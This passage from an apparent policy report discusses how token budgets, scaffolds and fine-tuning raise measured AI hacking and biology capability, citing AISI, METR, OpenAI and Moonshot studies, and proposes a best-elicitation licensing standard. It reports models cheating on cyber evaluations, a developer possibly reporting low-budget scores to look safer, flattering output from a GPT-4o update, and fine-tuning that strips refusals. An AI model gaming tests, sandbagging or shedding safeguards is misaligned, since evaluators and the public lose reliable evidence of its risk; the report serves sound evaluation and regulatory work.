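Long attempts also outgrow the model's context, which for some current models holds about 200,000 tokens. Scaffolds deal with this by compaction, which replaces older text with the model's own summary. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens, which allowed single attempts of up to 30 million tokens. The model can still lose details that it left out of the summary.

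Users can also spend tokens on repeated attempts. METR (2026) cites an extreme case in which AlphaCode, an early programming system, solved almost no problems on its first try, but over 15 percent with 1,000 tries and over 30 percent with a million. When answers cannot be checked automatically, however, choosing among them by vote or by another model's scores stops helping after several hundred attempts, according to an earlier study that METR quotes.

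McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, splitting the budget raised the share of questions solved at least once by models from 42 to 61 percent. On FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, the share rose only from 62.5 to 65.3 percent, and three of the newest models did worse. Newer models generally gained less from splitting because they made better use of one long attempt.

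### AISI's tests of hacking ability

Before November 2025, evaluators could set low computing limits and miss little of a model's capability. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular and published in March 2026, explains that many earlier models soon stopped improving with more computing because they lost track of their progress, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly.

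The two organisations reran part of their private test sets with much higher limits of 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular, using models released before and during November 2025. All the models did better with the larger budgets, and the newer ones improved more. On about 8 percent of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which almost anyone could afford.

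AISI found that the success rate S rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget b:

S(b) ≈ α + β log₂ b,

where α is a constant and β is the number of percentage points that each doubling adds. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with 5 percent success at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or about 4.6 doublings, so β would be about 5.4 points. Each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the one before. The line must also flatten eventually, since no success rate can pass 100 percent. AISI cautions that it had too few attempts to fix the true rates precisely, and that it could not fully separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model.

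A longer test gave a similar result. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the token budget, with no plateau. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent and required no technical sophistication from the operator.

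The 59 percent appears to be a relative gain. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens, and 59 percent more would be 15.6, close to the average of 16 that AISI gave in a later post for the same model with up to 100 million tokens. Better models made a larger difference than bigger budgets did. At a fixed 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps with GPT-4o to 9.8 with Opus 4.6, nearly a sixfold increase in 18 months.

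Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then became the first model to finish all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10. No model has finished with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have wrongly suggested that none of them could take over the network.

These results may overstate the danger to real companies. The simulated network is small and undefended, and the agent starts with access to it. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In some recorded successes, the model may therefore have exploited a flaw in the test, and a longer attempt gives it more time to find one.

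### Time horizons

To estimate a time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete), evaluators first time people on each task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, or ask experts for an estimate if they have no reliable times. They then run the model on all the tasks and fit a logistic curve to its successes and failures. If h is the human time for a task, a curve of this kind can take the form

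p(h) = 1 ÷ (1 + (h ÷ h₅₀)ᵏ),

where p is the chance of success and k describes how sharply it falls as tasks get longer. The model has an even chance on a task of length h₅₀, which is its 50 percent time horizon. AISI usually reports the stricter 80 percent horizon, the length at which p is 0.8. Neither figure is the time the model itself spends working, which is usually several times shorter.

In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest hacking tasks on every attempt with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. Under the same cap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's set. AISI deliberately set the cap low to keep results comparable over time, and because without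 it the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate an equivalent task length for them.

In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated horizons at different token budgets. Raising the budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, lengthened the 80 percent horizon of the most capable models at the time about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14. One recent model's horizon grew about sixfold, from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

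The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. In May the longest task in AISI's set took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more, so a 14-hour horizon seems to be longer than AISI could test directly. METR likewise warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

The budget also affects how fast progress appears. For models released in the year before the July post, the trend in time horizons was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every five months at the lower budget, they would double about every three months at the higher one. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a regulator who keeps testing with the same small budget will miss more of their capability with each generation.

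A larger budget adds capability partly because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI identified the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. This minimum grew roughly as the time a person needs, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times the tokens. A fixed budget will therefore tend to cut off the longest tasks first.

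However, the relationship is loose. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found a much weaker link between token use and expert-rated difficulty on *SWE-bench*, a set of 500 software repair tasks. Of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7 percent used more tokens than the average task expected to take over an hour. The link may be weaker partly because the tasks cover a narrow range of difficulty, since the experts expected only three of the 500 to take more than four hours.

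### Where extra tokens help

The study by McFadyen and colleagues, published in June 2026, is the broadest test of larger budgets. It covered up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 attempted five benchmarks in the same simple scaffold, with ten attempts at each task. The models could revise and resubmit their answers. They received feedback on whether each answer was right in half the attempts and no feedback in the rest. For hacking, the researchers reused AISI's earlier data.

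The table shows how much the average score rose from the budget that evaluators typically use to the larger one in the study. Where typical budgets vary, the table gives the highest one.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget, tokens | Budget in the study, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
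| TerminalBench | computer tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software repair | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied widely from model to model, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. Tokens also matter on the two software benchmarks, even though the gains there were small. In its July post, AISI reports that performance on them rose by about 25 percent between 1 million and 10 million tokens, and typical budgets for these benchmarks are already large enough to capture most of that increase.

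On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. A model that gives medical advice gets no such feedback, and thinking for longer does not supply a fact it never learned. Results on Humanity's Last Exam, from the same experiment, support this explanation. Repeated submissions added 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 points when they did not. The explanation is worrying for licensing because a hacker learns at once whether an attack has worked.

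A larger computing budget may also help attackers more than defenders. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, on offensive and defensive tasks. On hacking challenges, its success rate was 76.1 percent with up to $0.80 per attempt and 86.4 percent with up to $2.10. On investigations of past break-ins, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0 to 73.9 percent. The defensive tasks came from a single old public dataset, so the contrast needs testing elsewhere.

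A weak model with a large budget doesn't necessarily match a strong one. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark on analog circuit layout, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with an average of 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. Most agents in that test could still have gained from more tokens. Newer models aren't better at everything either. AISI found that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the test set.

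*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) makes the best case that larger budgets add limited capability. Using published scores, Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns and eventual plateaus among models from every period he examined. On a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with a tenth of the computing needed about 14 times as many tokens to reach the same score (1.6 million compared with 111,300). He concludes that training still limits what a model can do at any budget. However, his data come mostly from question-and-answer tests, and AISI found the strongest gains in long tasks with tools. The findings also conflict less than they seem to, because scores that rise in a straight line against the logarithm of the budget also show diminishing returns for each extra token.

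### Falling prices

A fixed budget buys more tokens when the price drops. According to Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, OpenAI announced a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on 26 June 2026 and cut its price by 80 percent on 30 July. Users could then buy five times as many Luna tokens for the same money, without a new scaffold or fine-tuning.

If each doubling of tokens adds β points, a price cut that multiplies the number of tokens a user can afford by f adds β log₂ f points, whatever the user was spending before. A fivefold increase is about 2.3 doublings, which would add about 12.5 points at the 5.4 points per doubling in AISI's illustration. No one has measured such a gain for Luna.

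Prices have also fallen more widely. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that the average price firms paid for tokens fell 41 percent between March and September 2026, so the same budget could buy 1.7 times as many. But Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that the price of renting AI chips rose that year, so someone who runs an open-weight model on rented chips may not have benefited.

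Other estimates of falling costs are much larger. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. Ruiloba Portilla estimates a median factor of 73 a year for a given score on one index. Both estimates follow the cheapest model that reaches the score at each date, so they include price falls that come from better models. They show how quickly an ability becomes affordable, but they overstate how quickly one approved model becomes cheaper to run.

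### A licence granted on one score

AISI recommends that evaluators report a capability curve, which plots a model's score against its budget. One score is enough if the curve has flattened. McFadyen and colleagues checked for this by comparing the score y at the largest budget b with the score at half of it:

g = (y(b) − y(b ÷ 2)) ÷ log₁₀ 2.

The result, g, is the number of points that a tenfold increase in the computing budget would add if the curve kept its slope. A curve counted as still rising if g was at least 1. By this standard, all ten models tested on AISI's set of short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

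A score from a rising curve is a lower bound on what the model can do, and the slope suggests that the model would do better with more tokens. In the earlier notation, this would mean that C(m, e₀, b₀) is less than C(m, e₀, b) for some larger budget b. If people can already afford b on the day of approval, the difference belongs to the elicitation gap. If b becomes affordable only after a price cut, the difference is growth after approval. A flat curve is better evidence of the model's limit but doesn't prove it has been reached, because a different scaffold might still raise the score.

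A regulator might refuse approval to any model that succeeds at a set of dangerous tasks more than 20 percent of the time. Under that rule, it would approve the model in AISI's illustration if it tested the model with a budget of 2 million tokens, but refuse it with a budget of 50 million. The decision would depend on a budget that the law may not mention.

Attackers can have much larger budgets than testers. In the lecture *RL for LLMs*, OpenAI researcher Brown (2026) says that safety tests usually cost less than $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million. That is 100,000 times as much, or nearly 17 doublings, and AISI's published curves do not extend nearly that far. Testers also have to repeat many tasks many times to get a reliable estimate, whereas an attacker may need only one success. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, from August 2026, notes that some evaluations of frontier models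 already require hundreds of millions of tokens.

A developer that runs its own tests can also choose a budget that keeps the score low. *OpenAI Learns to Limbo*, a commentary from July 2026, notes that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a hacking benchmark was still rising at the largest budget OpenAI showed, where it was just below the score of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The commentator wonders whether OpenAI wanted the model to look less dangerous, but admits having no evidence. Whatever the motive, a regulator who saw only the final score could not have known that it was still rising.

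If the provider of a hosted model limits tokens, the limit has to apply to the total across a customer's sessions, because a scaffold can carry a summary from one session into the next. It also has to cover accounts used together, which the provider may find hard to detect.

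## How fine-tuning by others adds capability

Unlike prompts, scaffolds and larger budgets, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. It can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, which exposes ability the model already had. It can also make the model better at a particular kind of work.

Removing refusals is fairly easy and works on practically any open-weight model. How much skill an outsider can add is less clear. In 2025, OpenAI's experts managed to add very little hacking skill to one of the company's models. In 2026, Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained one of its existing models further and raised the model's success rate on a test of exploiting software flaws from 33 to 81 percent.

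### Refusals and skill

Developers train their models to decline requests for help with weapons or break-ins, and a refusal looks the same as an inability in a test score. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained it not to refuse and added some biology training, it beat the human experts, who scored about 20 percent.

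In the earlier notation, an ability that the model has but refuses to use is part of the elicitation gap, since anyone could have reached it on the day of approval. Testers can close that part of the gap by testing a version that doesn't refuse. Skills added by fine-tuning are harder to classify. Fine-tuning is one of the enhancements in E(t), so a skill also belongs to the gap if a modifier could have taught it to the model with the data and money available at approval. It counts as growth only if teaching it became possible later.

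People already remove refusals on a large scale. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards, and cite research on others tuned for malicious tasks. In their view, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can only make removal more laborious.

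Adding capability usually takes specialised data, expertise and more computing power, but it doesn't require bad intentions. Wallace and colleagues point out that training a model for general science or cybersecurity could give it dangerous capabilities as a by-product. A rule aimed only at malicious modifiers would not cover such cases.

### What the developer can see

The publisher of an open-weight model sees none of this, because people fine-tune their copies on their own machines. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. According to the Centre for Future Generations,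 a think tank, hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with refusals removed have appeared since its release.

In hosted fine-tuning, the customer supplies the training data and the provider trains a copy of the model that stays on the provider's computers. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's service, Tinker, which also lets customers design much of the training process. The provider keeps its usual control over a hosted model and can also screen each training job. Thinking Machines accepts that hosted fine-tuning allows more misuse than access to an unmodified model, but less than publishing the weights. Screening is imperfect, and researchers have shown that models can be tampered with through hosted services too.

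A provider can also keep a strong ability from most users. When OpenAI was about to release its Astra model in September 2026, it planned to give only a limited group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*).

Hosted fine-tuning happens on computers that the licensee or its partner controls, so a licence can require the licensee to screen jobs and keep records. With open weights, the regulator has to decide in advance about every modification people might make.

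### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate the effect of such modifications on its own model. The company explains in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, a summary dated 5 August 2025, that the results contributed to its decision to release the model.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but could do a lot of further training on a finished one. To simulate such an attack, the researchers used OpenAI's most effective in-house methods to train gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two versions, further in biology and hacking.

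The comparison model was o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models. OpenAI's safety rules set a capability threshold called High, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in both fields, so a fine-tuned gpt-oss that was weaker than o3 would presumably be below it too.

In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge but did worse on the other three in-house tests. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 (a Chinese open-weight model) with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing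 refusals and to the browsing tool.

In hacking, neither of these helped much. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so refusals had not been hiding any ability. Browsing turned up something useful only 4 percent of the time. After training on 264 challenges from hacking contests, the model scored slightly higher on a separate professional-level set, but the gain was within the margin of error and the score stayed below o3's. Every model scored zero on five simulated networks unless it got hints.

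The model failed mostly because it misjudged how long commands would take, made mistakes with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon, problems that had little to do with hacking. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent, so Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that training on hacking alone added little. METR's experiments with GPT-4 had suggested much the same about scaffolds.

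The researchers also tried several additions to their main method. For hacking, they trained the model on a stronger model's successful attempts and, separately, had it propose several actions at each step and choose the best. None of these additions raised the score by more than four points. In biology, taking the most common of many answers did not improve the score.

Repeated attempts let the model solve more challenges, but the researchers estimated from a fitted curve that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set at least once. An attacker privately searching open-source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live system would risk being noticed long before then.

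### Weak points in the comparison

OpenAI's argument about absolute danger rests on two inequalities:

fine-tuned gpt-oss < o3 < High.

These results are only a lower bound on how capable gpt-oss can become. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and contained no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. They also used simple scaffolds and didn't try restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Anyone can still download gpt-oss and apply methods developed after August 2025.

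The right-hand side depends on OpenAI's judgement of o3. The fine-tuned model roughly equalled o3 in SecureBio's tests, so in biology the argument depends almost entirely on that judgement. By then OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, which suggests that the threshold was not far above its current models.

OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss would add little to what people could already download. It compared the model with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, though some of its leads were small enough to be due to chance. On most of the tests, at least one rival scored about as well as the original gpt-oss without browsing. OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rivals, so it underestimated what an attacker could get from them. The comparison therefore probably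 overstated gpt-oss's lead and the risk it added.

Comparing a model to its rivals can allow more risk over time, because the rivals keep improving. Suppose a regulator approves any open-weight model that scores no more than 3 percentage points above the best one already available on a test of dangerous skills. Ten successive releases could raise the best score from 20 to 50 percent, and each would be approved. Wallace and colleagues warn of this danger themselves and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

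### Open-weight models in 2026

The models OpenAI used for comparison are now well out of date. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares open-weight models with the hosted models that match them in hacking. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also considered it probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated network attack called "The Last Ones", it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

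AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but this was no real obstacle because the testers could just ask again. An attempt at the network attack with 100 million tokens cost about $1.19 using DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 using either Claude model.

Later that month AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in the days before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests, ExploitBench and "The Last Ones". ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs and measures how far it gets towards a working attack.

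| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | significantly higher |
| ExploitBench, flaws on which the model could run its own code | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| "The Last Ones", average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best hosted models did so in six and seven attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The two institutes conclude that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to. They call the results preliminary, partly because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found Kimi K3 much more reliable than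 GLM-5.2 over long attacks, although it had no verified success on Irregular's hardest set.

Eleven months earlier, o3 and every version of gpt-oss had failed on all of OpenAI's simulated networks when given no hints. The comparison is loose because the networks differ, but "weaker than o3" would still be a poor description of the models anyone can download now.

By December the lag depended heavily on the type of task. Amazon (2026) published these scores on software tasks and scientific computing when it released its own open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December:

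| Benchmark | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | Best hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, public | 77.9 | 74.2 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science, public | 35.7 | 21.3 | 70.2 |
| AI SWE, Amazon's own | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon, Amazon's own | 13.1 | 20.5 | 72.6 |

An open-weight model leads on the first benchmark. On Amazon's very long tasks, the best hosted model scores more than three times as high as Ergo. Amazon had an interest in tests that favour Ergo, and none of the four tests directly measures a dangerous ability. The long tasks are probably the most relevant to hacking, since a network attack also requires an agent to keep going for many steps.

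### Three months of further training on Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test than gpt-oss of how much a finished model can still improve. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more computing spent on post-training. Moonshot announced it on 23 October 2026, about three months after K3.

Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent of the tasks in Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, up from 33.3 percent for Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A version that Moonshot trained without removing any hacking material solved 90.5 percent.

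Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking skill rose steadily with more post-training. Moonshot traced the skill to security material mixed into the general training data and to security tasks among its thousands of training exercises. Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, which is more plausible for the general data than for the security tasks.

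This seems to conflict with the gpt-oss study, perhaps because the two models were trained differently. OpenAI added narrow training in hacking and left the model's general weaknesses as an agent in place. Moonshot trained its model jointly across hundreds of fields, which may have corrected the kind of weaknesses that held gpt-oss back. Moonshot probably also used far more computing power, although it hasn't disclosed how much.

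Few outsiders could repeat this. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 20 times as many as gpt-oss-120b, and training it takes a great many chips. Another large AI company or a government could do it, however, and they would need only the published weights to start. Anyone who took the July assessment of Kimi K3 as a measure of what those weights could become would have been badly wrong by October. (Moonshot's test is different from ExploitBench, so its 33.3 percent has no connection with the 32 percent that the two institutes measured.)

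Moonshot's removal of the security material reduced the model's gain by only 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57 points it would otherwise have gained. OpenAI got a similar result with gpt-oss. It roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in the initial training, and the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model trained without that cut. Casper and colleagues cite other studies in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological risks, so the method's effectiveness may depend on how thoroughly developers apply it. It may also work better for biology, where much of the danger lies in specific facts, than for hacking, which has much in common with ordinary programming.

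Moonshot justified the release partly by arguing that K3.1 Pro remained behind hosted models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot also reported that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored higher, at 85.7 percent. OpenAI had used the same kind of argument in 2025, but for a model that could barely improve on professional hacking challenges. K3.1 Pro, released in 2026, can exploit four in five of the real flaws in Moonshot's test.

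### Fine-tuning tests since gpt-oss

At least one later developer has followed OpenAI's example in part. Before releasing its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions that complied with harmful requests and tested them for dangerous skills. These versions performed about as well as existing open-weight models and gave no new help with hacking or with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release.

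This covers only half of what OpenAI did. Thinking Machines removed the refusals but does not describe any attempt to add skill, so a regulator can learn from its result about ability already in the model, but little about what a determined modifier could teach it. The company also relied on a comparison with other open-weight models, though it considers this necessary but not sufficient.

Moonshot's comparison of K3.1 Pro with its unfiltered version gives a rough idea of what capability a modifier could restore by putting the security material back. It can't fully replace a fine-tuning test, because a modifier could use better material than Moonshot removed. The Centre for Future Generations notes that developers have no shared standard for what to check before they publish weights. A licensing authority could supply one by requiring worst-case fine-tuning in its tests.

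### AI agents that do the fine-tuning

Expertise was one of the main things OpenAI's imagined attacker needed. Wallace and colleagues thought a typical novice would be unable even to assemble some of their biology data. AI agents may lower this barrier by doing the work themselves.

PostTrainBench, a public benchmark, measures how well AI agents can improve a base model. According to Epoch AI, an agent gets a model with 1 to 4 billion parameters, one Nvidia H100 chip and ten hours to improve the model as much as it can. It must find or create the training data, choose a method, write the code and decide how to divide the computing time. It gets no starter code, and no person may help it. Its score is an average over four base models and seven tests, so an agent cannot do well with one good recipe for one subject.

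The benchmark's task is much smaller than the attack OpenAI imagined. If an H100 costs $3 an hour, the ten hours cost $30, while a budget of $1 million would buy more than 330,000 hours. Training a model the size of gpt-oss or Kimi K3 also requires coordinating many chips, which the benchmark doesn't test. The benchmark's base models have had no post-training, so an agent can make easy improvements that a developer has usually already made to a released model. A high score would show that an agent can replace a competent engineer on a small job, but it would be weaker evidence that the agent can add dangerous skill to a well-trained model.

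The average could also understate how useful agents are to an attacker. Someone who wants a model for one purpose can ignore six of the seven tests, and an agent with a mediocre average may still do well on the relevant one. Removing refusals is easier still, because it doesn't require teaching the model anything new.

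## Testing before approval with the best available elicitation

Testers can use prompts, scaffolds, large token budgets and fine-tuning before approval, just as others can afterwards. A "best available elicitation" standard would require a licence applicant or a government tester to use these methods and to judge the model by its best result. In the earlier notation, the aim is to bring the tested capability C(m, e₀, b₀) as close as possible to H(t₀), the most that anyone could get from the model on the day of approval.

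Company policies and a European code of practice already contain parts of such a standard, mostly in loose terms. Government tests in 2026 showed that careful elicitation can reveal a great deal but can also endanger people outside the test.

### What testers would have to do

Testers first have to decide whose abilities they are trying to match. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a guide by practitioners, connects the design of a test to a threat model, which is an account of who might cause harm and how. A criminal with an ordinary subscription can write prompts and build a scaffold, while a state with a copy of the weights can also fine-tune them. If an actor A has the enhancements E_A and can afford budgets up to B_A, the test should estimate

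H_A(t₀) = the highest value of C(m, e, b) for any e in E_A and any b up to B_A.

Two careful teams that assume different actors will report different numbers for the same model, so a regulator has to specify the actor before testing starts.

The testers need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, with any outside filters switched off. Otherwise they may record a refusal as an inability, as happened when gpt-oss scored zero on questions about biological threats. A separate test is needed to measure how well the refusals and filters hold up against a determined user.

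Next, testers give the model a strong scaffold and the tools the actor would have. They should try several scaffolds, since Liu and Han found none that was best for every model. They should develop their prompts and scaffolds on one set of tasks and measure the model on another, because a method tuned on the test tasks will look better than it is. However, a score on unfamiliar tasks may understate how well an attacker would do against one particular network, because the attacker can rehearse on a copy of it.

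For an open-weight model, testers should also fine-tune it on examples of the dangerous work, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They should do the same for a hosted model if its provider sells fine-tuning or someone might steal the weights.

Testers should then raise the token budget until the score stops rising. If it is still rising at the largest budget they can afford, as AISI found with short hacking tasks, they should report the whole curve of score against budget.

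After the test runs, reviewers have to read the records of the failures. METR's *Guidelines for Capability Elicitation* (2024) separates real failures, where the model lacks the ability, from spurious ones, which a modest amount of further work would fix. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, and reviewers find that in 15 of the 70 failures it had a sound plan but mishandled a tool or ran out of tokens. They can report 30 percent as demonstrated and up to 45 percent as achievable with modest further work. If the regulator's limit is 40 percent, its decision depends on whether it counts those 15 failures as tasks the model could solve.

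Telling real limits from fixable weaknesses takes judgement. OpenAI treated gpt-oss's general weaknesses in agentic tasks as real limits, but a third party with Moonshot's resources might have corrected them. Reviewers should examine successful attempts as well as failures, since AISI has found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

Finally, the testers report how hard they tried. AISI gives the number of runs and the token limit with its results. Its figure of 73 percent for Claude Mythos Preview on expert-level hacking tasks is an average over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. A licensing report would also need to list the methods that failed and those the testers didn't try. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that regulation should make developers state the assumptions behind their evaluations, and one assumption behind every low score is that the testers tried hard enough.

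### Existing rules and company policies

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a legal standard. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning elicitation that goes beyond accepted best practice. Signatories must reduce the risk that testers miss capabilities or that the model deceives them. The methods the chapter mentions include computing at the time of use, scaffolds, tools, prompts and fine-tuning.

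The code also sets two minimum conditions. The company has to match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. It also has to test the model the way others will use it, including in the kinds of products it knows people have built around similar models, unless it can rule out similar use of its own model. The second condition covers third-party enhancement, so if customers already run a rival's model in a powerful scaffold, the company should test its own model in an equivalent one.

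METR's guidelines cover procedure in more detail, including using separate development tasks and sorting failures. Company policies concentrate on the attacker. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework aims to approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model could get out of a model. It calls for testing at the most capable settings, with almost no refusals and the best scaffolds available at the time, and gives the release of weights as a reason to fine-tune. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy told testers to assume that outsiders might bypass the safeguards or steal the weights. They were to test versions of the model without safety training and consider the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use.

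These texts agree that testers should remove refusals and use good scaffolds. They don't specify how much effort is enough, and phrases such as "state of the art" let a company judge its own work unless a regulator checks it.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues found that this kind of vagueness was common. They graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic's framework highest at 34 percent and Cohere's lowest at 8 percent. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall by using practices already found in the industry.

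The grades cover whole frameworks, including audits and board oversight, so they are not scores for elicitation. They also measure what companies promised in writing, which may differ from what they do. Two findings still matter for testing. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and without that definition there is nothing to compare even an excellent test's result to. Many frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether the company kept its word.

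The law can make this worse. Stelling and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. The fines give companies an incentive to promise less. A licensing authority could remove that incentive by writing the elicitation standard itself.

### The best method or the likeliest attacker

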